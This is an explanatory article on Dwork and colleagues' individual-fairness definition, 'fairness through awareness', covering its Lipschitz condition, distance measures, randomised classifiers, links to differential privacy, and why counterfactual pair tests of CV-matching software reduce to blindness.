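# Fairness through awareness: treating similar individuals similarly, and its application to text-based matching

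## What does fairness through awareness ask for?

Fairness through awareness is a definition of fairness for procedures that sort people, such as those that admit students, grant loans, choose advertisements or shortlist job applicants. It requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar outcomes, and that someone state openly how similar any two people are. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), a computer science paper, set out the definition as a mathematical condition. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls it the first recognisable version of individual fairness in machine learning. Individual fairness is the family of requirements that compare how one person is treated with how another is treated, whereas most earlier measures compared groups.

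Research on hiring software often uses a narrower requirement, that two candidates who differ only in an attribute such as gender should get the same result. This is easier to test than the original requirement that similar individuals be treated similarly, but it guarantees less.

### Like cases

Suppose two people with nearly the same credit history, job and salary apply to the same bank for the same loan, and the bank lends to only one of them. Most people would agree that the bank owes the other applicant a reason. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) uses a pair like this to illustrate a breach of individual fairness.

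The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces this intuition to Aristotle, who held that we should treat like cases as like. It describes the principle as generally accepted, but empty until somebody names the features that make two cases alike. Perhaps the second loan applicant changed jobs a month ago. Whether that makes the two cases unlike depends on what job changes have to do with repaying loans, which Aristotle's maxim doesn't settle. By contrast, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalized the maxim in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* and found that it settles many more cases than we would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

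Binns points out that a trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so it automatically treats identical cases identically. Cases that are similar but not identical are harder because they require a measure of similarity.

Dwork and colleagues therefore start by assuming that a similarity metric exists. This is a function that takes any two people and returns a number, with 0 meaning that they should receive the same treatment. The metric is specific to a task, so two people might be close together as mortgage applicants but far apart as applicants for a nursing post. The classifier may use randomness, so "treatment" means a person's chances of each outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of an interview and a 30 per cent chance of a rejection. The difference between two people's chances must never exceed the distance between them under the metric. This requirement is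 called a Lipschitz condition.

This requirement only limits how differently two people may be treated. It does not specify who should get the loan, and a bank that gave every applicant the same chance would fully comply. Traditional accounts of comparative justice also require that unlike cases receive unlike treatment, and *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* notes that individual fairness leaves this out. Dwork and colleagues wanted that flexibility. For example, one advertiser may seek customers with good credit and another customers with poor credit, and both can respect the same metric of how similar people are in creditworthiness. Each institution picks, from all the procedures within the limit, the one that best serves its own aims.

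### Why not ignore the attribute, or equalise the rates?

A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not cause a person to get a worse outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists the usual ones from non-discrimination law, including race, gender, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation. An institution can try to keep such an attribute from doing harm in two obvious ways, both simpler than building a metric. It can withhold the attribute from the system, or it can check that the groups get good outcomes at the same rate. Much of the argument for fairness through awareness is based on how these two methods fail.

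Fairness through blindness, or unawareness, is the attempt to make a system fair by withholding the protected attribute from it. Such a blind system can still discriminate, because other information often reveals the attribute. This information is called a proxy; Dwork and colleagues use the term "redundant encoding". Their example is a social network that deletes the fields in which users state their sex and the sex they are interested in. An informal study of Facebook friendships had already found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict his own, so deleting the fields would hide very little. A system with months or years of browsing history can discriminate by a proxy that neither its builders nor its users know about. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, uses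 location as the proxy.

Blindness to group membership can also fail when no other feature acts as a proxy for it. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented students towards finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but knows only the majority's habits, selects for economics. It then picks the wrong members of the minority because it ignores group membership and so misses that the same line on a CV indicates different things about talent in each group.

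Statistical parity requires that groups receive each outcome at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge its appeal. If the rates match, the outcome carries no information about who belongs to which group, so proxies for group membership can't skew the rates. But parity concerns only group totals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the firm interviews ten of each, choosing the men by reading their applications carefully and the women by drawing names from a hat. Parity holds exactly, yet the best-qualified woman has only a one-in-ten chance of an interview.

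Carey and Wu describe this weakness as "laziness". It apparently occurs in practice. Dwork and colleagues report, from a private communication with the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, that some firms faced audits to ensure that they interviewed enough minority candidates, but took less care to invite the strongest ones. Worse, parity allows a firm that wants to stop hiring from a group to deliberately pick its unqualified members, let them fail, and point to their record afterwards. A requirement that protects each person against worse treatment than similar people receive would at least count the treatment of the woman whose name stayed in the hat as unfair.

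### The bank and the advertising network

The motivating case came from a front-page story in The Wall Street Journal. *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* (Steel and Angwin, 2010) described how the tracking company x+1 helped the bank Capital One decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. When a visitor opened the page, x+1 scanned the information passing between the visitor's computer and the site, looked up the computer's ZIP code, and used data from the research firm Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups. This took about a fifth of a second.

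The reporters asked eight people to try it. Two of them were shown different cards, though neither had typed in anything about themselves. Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, was placed in a group called "White Picket Fences", whose members have a median household income of $53,901. The bank showed her some of its least generous cards, meant for people with "average" credit. Thomas Burney, a building contractor elsewhere in Colorado, saw a single platinum card with no annual fee and an introductory interest rate of zero.

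According to x+1, none of its credit-card services used data on gender, ethnicity or age, so by its own account the system was blind to them. Yet the Nielsen groups included age bands (25 to 44 for "White Picket Fences"), and redlining relies on ZIP codes. Another tester, Teresa Britton, learned that her group was likely to buy rap music and read a hip-hop magazine. Britton is white and her husband is black, and she wondered whether the company had mixed them up. One anecdote proves little, and x+1 replied that the Nielsen data describe broad segments, not individuals. Still, excluding data on these traits does not rule out their influence through other data.

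Capital One said it did not use x+1 in lending decisions and that visitors could apply for any card they liked. Dwork and colleagues were concerned with steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which monitors fair lending, told Steel and Angwin that steering could break the law "depending on how they do it".

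To deal with a case like this, Dwork and colleagues distinguish the data owner, a trusted party that holds information about people, from the vendor, which wants those people sorted. In the newspaper's story, x+1 is the data owner and Capital One is the vendor. The vendor says how much it would lose from each possible assignment of a person to a category, so it can use all the market research it has paid for. The data owner then does the sorting, looking for the assignment that gives the vendor the smallest loss within the limits set by the metric. If the metric puts two visitors at distance zero, they have the same chances of landing in each category, and so of seeing each card, whatever the bank prefers.

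"Fairness Through Awareness" bases this arrangement on a "fundamental skepticism regarding the vendor". Its appended "catalog of evils" lists abuses, several of which are hard to spot from outside. In one of them, reverse tokenism, a bank is accused of refusing someone a loan because of her ethnicity, and responds by pointing to an obviously stronger applicant from the majority whom it also refused. By refusing one good customer, the bank can fend off every such complaint. Bad intent would be hard to prove in a case like that, but a limit that holds regardless of the vendor's intentions makes the proof unnecessary. In return, a vendor that respects the limit need not fear the regulator.

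However, the scheme shifts trust to another party. In the 2010 case, the "trusted party" was a business that charged its clients between $30,000 and $200,000 a month. An employer that screens its own applicants with its own software is both data owner and vendor, so nobody fills the trusted role unless an outsider takes it on.

### Where the awareness comes from

The title of the 2011 paper, *Fairness Through Awareness*, is a reply to fairness through blindness. Dwork and colleagues say that the "awareness" comes from the metric. To judge how alike two people are for a given task, you have to know what the facts about each of them mean, and that can depend on the group they come from, as it did for the students steered into engineering or finance. In the abstract of a talk on the work, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues write that treating similar people similarly requires understanding the subcultures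 within a population. The metric may therefore take the protected attribute into account, but it should not place two people far apart merely because they differ in it.

Given their view of vendors, Dwork and colleagues did not want the bank to supply this metric. They envisage that a regulator would typically impose it, or that a civil rights organisation would propose it. The metric should be public and open to argument and revision. Ideally it captures who is truly similar to whom, but otherwise it should be the best approximation a society can agree on. They point out that institutions already use such measures, including credit scores and admissions formulas, often without disclosing them. They also concede that justifying the assumption that a suitable metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

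### What a text-based matching system does

The examples so far involve credit cards and interviews and use many kinds of data about people, but much hiring software works on free text. A text-based matching system scores how well a CV fits a job advert, then uses the score to rank candidates for the job or jobs for the candidate. Keyword search, the older method, fails when the two texts use different words. In *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, give the example of a French advert for a "Conducteur PL" and a candidate who is a heavy goods vehicle driver, which is the same job.

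One way around this is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for a closer match. The software can embed all the CVs in advance, so when a new job comes in, it only has to embed the advert and look for the nearest CVs. This makes it possible to search millions of profiles. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at LinkedIn. LinkedIn trained a single model on records of which members had applied for which jobs, and uses it to embed job posts, member profiles and CVs.

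The alternative is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the CV and the advert as a single input and returns a score for the pair. It is typically more accurate because it can relate each word of the advert to each word of the CV, but it has to run separately for every pair, which takes a lot of computation when there are many pairs. Yashwant and colleagues note that systems therefore commonly use embeddings to retrieve a pool of candidates and a cross-encoder to refine the top of the list. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model for the second step. An embedding model retrieves the 20 most promising CVs for a job, and the language model reorders them, processing a few at a time alongside the job post.

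## What does the formal condition require?

Dwork and colleagues write V for the set of people and A for the set of possible outcomes. In the simplest case A has two members, such as "interview" and "reject". A classifier M takes a person x and returns M(x), which gives a probability for each outcome in A, and these probabilities add up to 1. The similarity metric d gives the distance between any two people, and a second measure, D, gives the distance between any two sets of probabilities. For every pair of people x and y in V, the classifier must satisfy

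D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

A mapping is Lipschitz when its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The multiple here is 1, so whoever sets the metric also decides how strict the rule is. Doubling every distance doubles the gap in treatment that the rule allows.

The condition applies to every pair of people, including pairs within the same group. With 1,000 applicants, that makes 499,500 comparisons, and a single violation means the condition is not met.

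### Two ways to measure a difference in treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The simpler one is the statistical distance, also known as total variation. For two sets of probabilities P and Q,

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all outcomes a, of |P(a) − Q(a)|.

Suppose one applicant has a 50 per cent chance of an interview, a 30 per cent chance of a place on the reserve list and a 20 per cent chance of rejection, and another's chances are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the statistical distance is 0.1. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) point out in *Fairness Under Composition* that when there are only two outcomes, this distance is the difference between the two people's chances of the good one. An applicant at distance 0.1 from someone with a 70 per cent chance of an interview must then have a chance between 60 and 80 per cent.

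The statistical distance never exceeds 1, so a metric that puts two people at distance 1 or more places no limit on how differently they are treated. The statistical distance therefore suits a metric that runs from 0 for people who should be treated the same to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. Dwork and colleagues regard the need for this scaling as a weakness.

Their alternative compares ratios instead of differences:

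D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of log max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}.

With this choice, the condition requires that no outcome be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. At distance 0.1 the permitted factor is about 1.1, and at distance 3 it is about 20. The metric no longer needs an upper bound, because distances far below 1 mean that two people are similar and distances far above 1 impose only a weak limit.

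The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. If one applicant has a 2 per cent chance of an interview and another has a 1 per cent chance, the statistical distance is only 0.01, the same as between chances of 51 and 50 per cent. The relative distance is 0.69 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. For a job with hundreds of applicants per interview, a metric that looks strict under the statistical distance could allow one applicant twice the chance of a very similar one.

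But the relative distance is restrictive in another way. If an outcome is possible for one person and impossible for another, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. An employer could therefore reject one applicant outright while giving another a chance of an interview only if the metric put them infinitely far apart, however unsuitable the first applicant was. Any classifier that satisfies the condition with the relative distance also satisfies it with the statistical distance and the same metric, but the reverse is not always true.

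### Why the outcomes are random

The formal condition uses probabilities because a yes-or-no rule without randomness can't treat two people slightly differently. If it accepts one person and rejects another, the statistical distance between their treatments is 1, the maximum. The condition therefore allows the rule to separate them only if the metric puts them at distance 1 or more.

Suppose 21 applicants are lined up from strongest to weakest, each at distance 0.05 from the next. A yes/no rule must treat each neighboring pair alike, so it must interview everybody or nobody, even though the strongest and weakest applicants are as different as the scale allows. A randomized rule can lower the chance of an interview by 0.05 at each step, from 1 for the strongest applicant to 0 for the weakest.

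Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that choosing at random from a short list of yes/no rules doesn't fully solve the problem. If people can vary continuously, any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike has a cut-off somewhere, and two almost identical people can fall on opposite sides of it and get different decisions whenever that rule is chosen. With 100 equally likely rules, such a pair will get different decisions at least 1 per cent of the time, however similar the two people are.

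Wu and colleagues raise the objection that a random procedure may treat the same person differently on two occasions, so an applicant who fails could simply apply again. As a remedy, they describe a procedure in which the institution draws one random number between 0 and 1, keeps it, and accepts everyone whose probability of acceptance is at least that number. Two people then get different decisions only if the number falls between their probabilities, so the condition still holds on average over the draw. Two applicants with the same 50 per cent chance always get the same decision under a shared number, whereas separate draws would give them different decisions half the time.

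However, the shared number makes the total interviewed less predictable. If every applicant has a 50 per cent chance, the firm interviews either all of them or none. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose an intermediate scheme that tends to give similar people the same threshold and dissimilar people different ones. In one of their examples, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that at least 76 per cent of pairs within distance 0.05 get the same decision.

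A fixed cut-off does not become fairer when applicants respond to it. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, studied people who can raise their scores at a cost, for instance by taking a course. Those slightly below the cut-off pay to reach it, and those further down give up. This moves the abrupt change in results to a lower score, where one person pays to reach the cut-off and is accepted, while a nearly equal person doesn't try and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili proved that a random cut-off can meet the condition if it is not too likely to fall within any narrow band of scores. They then used linear programming to find the most accurate cut-off distribution within that limit.

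### Choosing among the rules that comply

A classifier that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome satisfies the condition, but so do many others. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues use an unrestricted loss function L(x, a), which measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to give outcome a to person x. The task is to find the probabilities that minimize the average expected loss while keeping every pair of people within its limit.

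The problem is a linear program: it minimises a weighted sum of the unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each person. With two outcomes and the statistical distance, each pair of people contributes two constraints, so that neither person's probability of an outcome exceeds the other's by more than d(x, y). With the relative distance, each probability must be at most e^(d(x, y)) times the other person's probability of the same outcome. This constraint is also linear, because the metric fixes the multiplier in advance. Standard methods solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

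Suppose a firm has three applicants, A, B and C, with distances

- d(A, B) = 0.1,
- d(B, C) = 0.4,
- d(A, C) = 0.5.

The firm wants to interview only A. Its loss is 3 if it rejects A, plus 1 for each of B and C that it interviews. Without the condition, it interviews A alone and its loss is 0.

Under the statistical distance, if the firm interviews A for certain, B's chance of an interview can be no lower than 0.9. C's can fall to 0.5, which is 0.5 below A's and 0.4 below B's. With these chances, the expected loss is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Lowering all three chances by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the loss for A and subtract only 0.2 from the loss for B and C, so 1, 0.9 and 0.5 are the best the firm can do.

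| Rule | A | B | C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition, random outcomes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Condition, yes/no outcomes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Condition, exactly one interview | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 1.87 |

The third row shows how much randomness reduces the loss. All the distances are below 1, so a yes/no rule must treat the three applicants alike, and interviewing them all gives a lower loss than rejecting them all.

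The limits also combine across applicants. If a regulator raised d(A, C) to 0.9, nothing would change, because C's treatment must still be within 0.4 of B's, and B's within 0.1 of A's, which keeps A's and C's within 0.5 of each other. Dwork and colleagues don't strictly require d to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct distance never exceeds a detour, but the condition still applies the shorter limit when a detour is shorter. How much worse the firm may treat an applicant than the favourite is therefore limited by the shortest path between them, including paths through other applicants.

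The result also depends heavily on the loss assigned to each decision. If rejecting A carried a loss of only 1.5, the firm would do best with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, for an expected loss of 1.15. These chances would satisfy the condition just as well, even though the strongest applicant would lose half her chance purely so that the firm could avoid interviewing the other two.

With the relative distance and the same numbers, the firm would interview all three. If A is certain to be interviewed, A's chance of rejection is zero, and B's and C's must be zero too, because any finite multiple of zero is zero. Giving A a small risk of rejection would let the firm reject the others slightly more often, but with these numbers it would lose more than it gained. The same d can therefore describe a loose rule under one measure and a very strict one under the other, so a regulator has to set d and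 D together.

### A fixed number of places

The basic linear program lets the firm interview as many people as it likes. Real employers usually have a fixed number of interview slots, which adds the constraint that the candidates' chances of an interview must sum to that number. If the firm in the example has one slot, the optimum gives A, the favourite, a chance of roughly 0.53, B 0.43 and C 0.03.

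Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, describe a general solution for candidates with numerical scores, and credit the proof that it is optimal to a 2023 paper by Bairaktari and colleagues. The metric is the difference between two candidates' scores times a fixed multiplier. Each candidate's chance of selection is their score times the same multiplier, plus a constant that is the same for all candidates and makes the chances add up to the number of places. Results above 1 are reduced to 1, so the strongest candidates are certain of a place, and results below 0 are raised to 0, so the weakest have no chance. With a multiplier of 2 and a constant of −0.6, for example, candidates who score 0.4 and 0.7 have chances of 0.2 and 0.8.

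Many research funders now run lotteries. They typically fund every proposal above one threshold, reject every proposal below another, and give all those in between the same chance. Two proposals with nearly equal scores on either side of a threshold then have very different chances of being funded, which violates the Lipschitz condition.

Goldberg and colleagues mainly studied a related property, smoothness, which requires that a small change in one review have only a small effect on anyone's chances. Using real data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that changing a single review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs. Smoothness compares two versions of a competition, while the fairness condition compares two candidates in the same competition, so neither property implies the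 other.

### People outside the list

The linear program produces probabilities for the people on a given list. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that an institution may have only a sample of people and must then extend the classifier to others. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, showed that a classifier that satisfies the condition perfectly on its training data may violate it for new people. They also constructed a task for which a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate classifier exists, but proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient learning method that must produce a perfectly fair classifier can do much better than guessing.

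Rothblum and Yona relax the condition to allow a few breaches. For two people drawn at random from the population, the gap in treatment may exceed d(x, y) plus a small allowance γ with probability at most α. This weaker condition does carry over from a large enough sample to the population, and they give efficient algorithms that achieve it for two common kinds of classifier. But it no longer protects every individual, which was part of the original condition's appeal. If α is 1 per cent, a group much larger than 1 per cent of the population still has protection on average, but a particular person or a very small group may have none.

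### What later steps can do to the guarantee

Dwork and colleagues note that if a classifier satisfies the condition, any further processing of its outcome, random or not, preserves the guarantee. This is because the later step depends only on the outcome. If that step applies the same rule to everyone in a category, two people's chances of the final results can't be further apart than their chances of the categories were. In the advertising case, x+1 could assign visitors to categories fairly, and Capital One could then attach any credit card to any category without breaking the guarantee.

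This protection no longer holds if the later step uses anything besides the outcome. If Capital One also used a visitor's ZIP code to choose a card, the guarantee for the categories would not extend to the cards.

A later step may also depend on who else was selected. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives a simple example. A company divides its candidates into teams and hires one team at random, with each team equally likely. It then gives everyone on that team a top score if the team is a particular favourite, and zero otherwise. Every candidate has the same chance of being hired, and everyone on the hired team gets the same score, but two equally good candidates on different teams may have completely different prospects once hired.

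In a more realistic version, the company hires a team fairly and later promotes its best performer. If it nearly always pairs minority candidates with a stronger colleague from the majority, the minority candidates will rarely be promoted. The company might mean well, for example by wanting to give each of them a mentor. An auditor who checked hiring and promotion separately would find nothing wrong with either.

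Two fair classifiers can also interfere with each other when they run together. Dwork and Ilvento consider an employer and a grocery service competing for the only advert space on a web page. Suppose the grocery service always wins when both bid. Two users are equally suited to the job, so the employer always bids for both, but the grocery service bids for one of them 60 per cent of the time and for the other 20 per cent. If the users differ enough as grocery customers, both advertisers satisfy the condition for their own task. But the first user sees the job advert 40 per cent of the time and the second sees it 80 per cent of the time. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, some pair of individually fair classifiers will fail in this way, whatever rule decides who wins when both bid.

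These failures matter for recruitment because it usually involves more than one decision. A fairness guarantee for CV-screening software covers the interview list only if whoever draws up the list uses only the software's output.

### The link to differential privacy

The Lipschitz condition generalises differential privacy, an earlier standard for protecting personal data. A differentially private system answers questions about a database with enough randomness that the answers reveal very little about any single record. The Lipschitz condition becomes the definition of ε-differential privacy when databases replace people, D is the relative distance, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that are in only one of them. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record makes any answer at most about 1.1 times as likely.

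Privacy researchers have used the general form too. Kleinberg and Ligett (2010), in *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics*, defined privacy with an arbitrary distance between inputs, which later work usually calls metric privacy. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) explains its appeal when each user submits a single record. Ordinary differential privacy would make each record almost indistinguishable from every other, leaving the data nearly useless. Metric privacy requires only that similar records be hard to tell apart.

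The condition serves different purposes in privacy and fairness. A privacy researcher wants to stop an observer from working out which of two databases produced an answer, while a bank's regulator wants two similar customers to get similar offers. But the trade-off has the same form. The data analyst wants an accurate answer and the bank wants an accurate picture of each customer, and both have to accept some noise. This similarity allowed Dwork and colleagues to borrow tools and proofs from privacy research.

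### The cost of comparing people in many respects

One such tool, the exponential mechanism, replaces the linear program with a formula. McSherry and Talwar devised it for privacy in 2007. The linear program becomes unwieldy for large populations because each pair of people has its own constraints, and a million people form about 500 billion pairs.

Dwork and colleagues apply the exponential mechanism to a setting where the outcomes are people. The classifier assigns each person x a randomly chosen stand-in y, and the decision-maker treats x as if she were y. The decision-maker's loss is the distance d(x, y), so the best stand-in for the decision-maker is x herself. The mechanism gives each possible stand-in a weight of e^−d(x, y) and divides by the sum of the weights so the probabilities add to 1. Someone at distance 3 from x has about a twentieth of the weight of x herself.

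Dwork and colleagues state that this satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the relative distance, but in general the formula needs a correction. The corresponding theorem by Kleinberg and Ligett guarantees only an upper bound of twice the distance, because moving from one person to another changes the sum of the weights as well as each weight. For example, if one applicant is at distance 1 from ten others, who are identical to one another for the task, she stands in for herself about 21 per cent of the time and for each of the others about 3.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 6, but the condition allows only about 2.7 at distance 1. Halving the distance in the exponent, so that the weights are e^(−d(x, y)/2), fixes this and changes only the constants in the results below.

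The mechanism's loss depends on how many similar people surround each person, and in how many directions. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the doubling dimension. If a ball is the set of all people within a given distance of someone, the doubling dimension is the smallest number k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. On a line, two half-size intervals cover an interval, so k is 1. In a plane, seven half-size discs are needed to cover a disc, so k is about 2.8. In ordinary geometric spaces, k grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A credit score puts people on a line, whereas a metric that compares them separately on dozens of skills may have a much larger k.

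Dwork and colleagues proved that if k is bounded and no two people are extremely close together, the exponential mechanism's average loss stays below a constant, however many people there are. The weights fall exponentially with distance, while the number of people within a given distance grows only as a power of that distance, so distant stand-ins add little to the average loss. But the constant grows quickly with k. They describe the growth as exponential, and the expression in their proof also contains a factorial, which grows faster.

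That defect is due partly to the condition itself, not just the mechanism. Dwork and colleagues also proved that for every k ≥ 2 there are populations with doubling dimension of order k in which any classifier that satisfies the condition with the relative distance has an average loss at least proportional to k.

The proof uses a counting argument. In a suitable population, a typical person x has about 4^k others within distance k of her, all well separated from one another. If the classifier were accurate, each of these people would usually get a stand-in close to themselves. Since x is within distance k of each of them, the condition would force her to get a stand-in near each one with probability at least about half e^−k. These neighbourhoods don't overlap, so the probabilities add up. But 4^k times e^−k grows without limit as k increases, and a total probability can't exceed 1, so no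 classifier can be accurate for this population.

A relative distance far above 1 means that two people are very dissimilar. A loss proportional to k therefore means that, when k is large, the decision-maker must often treat people in this kind of population as if they were someone quite unlike them. Only a looser metric would avoid this, and it would protect people less. A metric that includes many independent features of each applicant can make fair treatment much less informative for the employer, even though it may look more careful than a single score.

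The lower bound is linear and the upper bound is exponential, and Dwork and colleagues asked whether anyone could improve the upper one. Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2024) studied the same trade-off in *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff*, under metric privacy, which has the same mathematical form as the condition with the relative distance. For a ball in an ordinary geometric space, they found that the smallest achievable error grows linearly with the number of dimensions until it reaches the size of the ball. This is the error for the worst-placed person, so the average error can't be higher. The condition therefore doesn't force the error to grow exponentially in spaces of this kind. However, they did not address how long the best procedure would take to compute, and speed was the reason for using the exponential mechanism.

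## Is it enough to compare people who differ only in a protected attribute?

Checking the Lipschitz condition requires a similarity metric, and a suitable one may not exist. One shortcut is to check only the easiest cases, such as two applicants who match in everything except gender. It seems safe to call them similar without defining a general measure of similarity.

Recruitment research has used this narrow definition of similarity. In *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) count two people as similar if they differ only in the sensitive attribute, and require a system to put both in the same class. They take this definition from a 2020 paper by Ruoss and colleagues. For software that ranks candidates, they follow Markert and colleagues in saying that two candidates who differ only in gender should hold nearby positions in the list. Only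 two of the 22 studies in their overview use individual fairness at all.

Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, give the same kind of example outside recruitment. To illustrate unfair treatment of individuals, they describe two people who have the same occupation, education and weekly hours and differ only in gender. A model predicts a high salary for one and a low salary for the other.

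Two records or texts that differ only in a protected attribute form a counterfactual pair. The pair condition requires that both members of every such pair get the same or nearly the same outcome.

### Why the pair condition amounts to blindness

Suppose each applicant's record has one field, a, for the protected attribute, and other fields, z, for everything else. The records (a, z) and (a′, z) are then a counterfactual pair. If the metric puts every such pair at distance 0, the Lipschitz condition becomes

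D(M(a, z), M(a′, z)) ≤ 0.

A distance can't be negative, and both of the measures that Dwork and colleagues consider for D are 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. So

M(a, z) = M(a′, z) for all a, a′ and z,

which is the exact pair condition.

Let a₀ be any value of the protected attribute, and let g(z) = M(a₀, z). By the pair condition, M(a, z) = g(z) for every a, so a system that never received a could produce the same outcomes. Conversely, a system that receives only z has to treat (a, z) and (a′, z) alike, because its input is the same in both cases. For records with separate fields, the exact pair condition and blindness therefore allow exactly the same outcomes.

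Relaxing "the same" to "nearly the same" changes little. Suppose the system's output distributions for the two members of a pair may differ by up to ε in statistical distance. With two genders, averaging the probabilities that the system gives to the two versions of each record produces a blind system that never differs from the original by more than ε/2.

A study that cites Dwork and colleagues' principle but checks only counterfactual pairs has therefore gone back to the blindness they rejected.

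The proof also requires the condition to hold for every combination of a and z, including combinations that no real applicant has. Because detailed records rarely match exactly, a thousand real applicants may not include a single counterfactual pair, and a condition applied only to them would then rule out nothing. Researchers therefore have to create the second member of each pair by altering a copy of the first.

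The equivalence fails for text because a CV has no separate field for gender. A first name may signal gender, but so may a pronoun, a sports team or a period of maternity leave. Suppose testers swap only the first names, and the software gives both versions of every CV the same score. The score doesn't respond to those swaps, but it may still respond to a women's football team mentioned in both versions. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the score is independent of gender. An embedding has no separate field for gender either, since changing one word can alter every number in it.

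### What the pair condition leaves out

Since the pair condition amounts to blindness, it does nothing about proxies. Suppose software rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than six months, and 30 out of 100 women and 5 out of 100 men have one. Changing the gender on a record never changes the result, so the pair condition holds, yet the rule rejects six times as many women as men. That might be defensible if long gaps made people worse at the job. Under fairness through awareness, whoever wrote the metric would have to specify how far apart a gap puts two applicants, whereas the pair condition doesn't require that judgment.

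The pair condition also covers very few of the possible comparisons between people. If z can take 1,000 values and there are two genders, there are 2,000 possible records and 1,999,000 pairs. Only 1,000 of these, or 0.05 per cent, are counterfactual pairs. The condition doesn't limit how differently an employer treats the people in any other pair. It would allow an employer to guarantee an interview to a man with 60 months' experience and give no chance to a woman with 59 months and an otherwise identical CV, or to reject everybody born in March.

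Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If swapping a name changes the score, the software is responding to something that should make no difference, and we can tell this without a similarity metric. Software that passes may still treat people unfairly in many other ways.

### When the same CV means different things

So far the pair condition looks too weak, but it can also demand the wrong thing. In the example of the two cultures that Dwork and colleagues describe, the minority steers its most talented students towards engineering and the majority steers its own towards finance. Suppose 1,000 students apply to a firm, and their CVs differ only in the subject they studied. With invented numbers, the applicants might look like this:

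| Group and subject | Students | Highly talented | Blind firm | Firm that knows both cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, finance | 450 | 360 | Interviews | Interviews |
| Majority, engineering | 450 | 90 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Minority, finance | 50 | 10 | Interviews | Rejects |
| Minority, engineering | 50 | 40 | Rejects | Interviews |

The blind firm can judge students only by their subject. Of the 500 finance graduates, 370 are highly talented, compared with 130 of the 500 engineers, so it interviews the finance graduates. It meets 360 of the majority's 450 highly talented students but only 10 of the minority's 50. Statistical parity holds because half of each group gets an interview, and the pair condition also holds. The firm that knows both cultures also holds 500 interviews, but it meets 400 highly talented students instead of 370, and the additional 30 all come from the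 minority.

This second firm breaks the pair condition because it treats two engineers with identical CVs differently, but it can still satisfy fairness through awareness. Suppose the metric puts two students at distance 0 if their subjects are equally good signs of talent in their own cultures, and at distance 1 otherwise. Minority engineers are then at distance 0 from majority finance graduates and 1 from majority engineers, so the firm's choices satisfy the definition.

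Adding the pair condition to this metric would force the firm to give every student the same chance. The metric requires the same treatment for minority engineers and majority finance graduates, and the pair condition requires the same treatment for all engineers and for all finance graduates. The Lipschitz condition implies the pair condition only if the metric puts counterfactual pairs at distance 0, and here a sensible metric doesn't.

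There are good reasons to be wary of this argument. The blind firm interviews the ten highly talented minority students who studied finance, but the other firm doesn't, because of what most people in their group do. The same reasoning can work against a whole group. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, an article on how courts and researchers detect discrimination, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) points out that segregation and neglect have created large average differences in school quality between Black and white neighbourhoods in most major US cities. An employer might therefore give less weight to a high-school diploma when the applicant is Black, and could call that awareness too.

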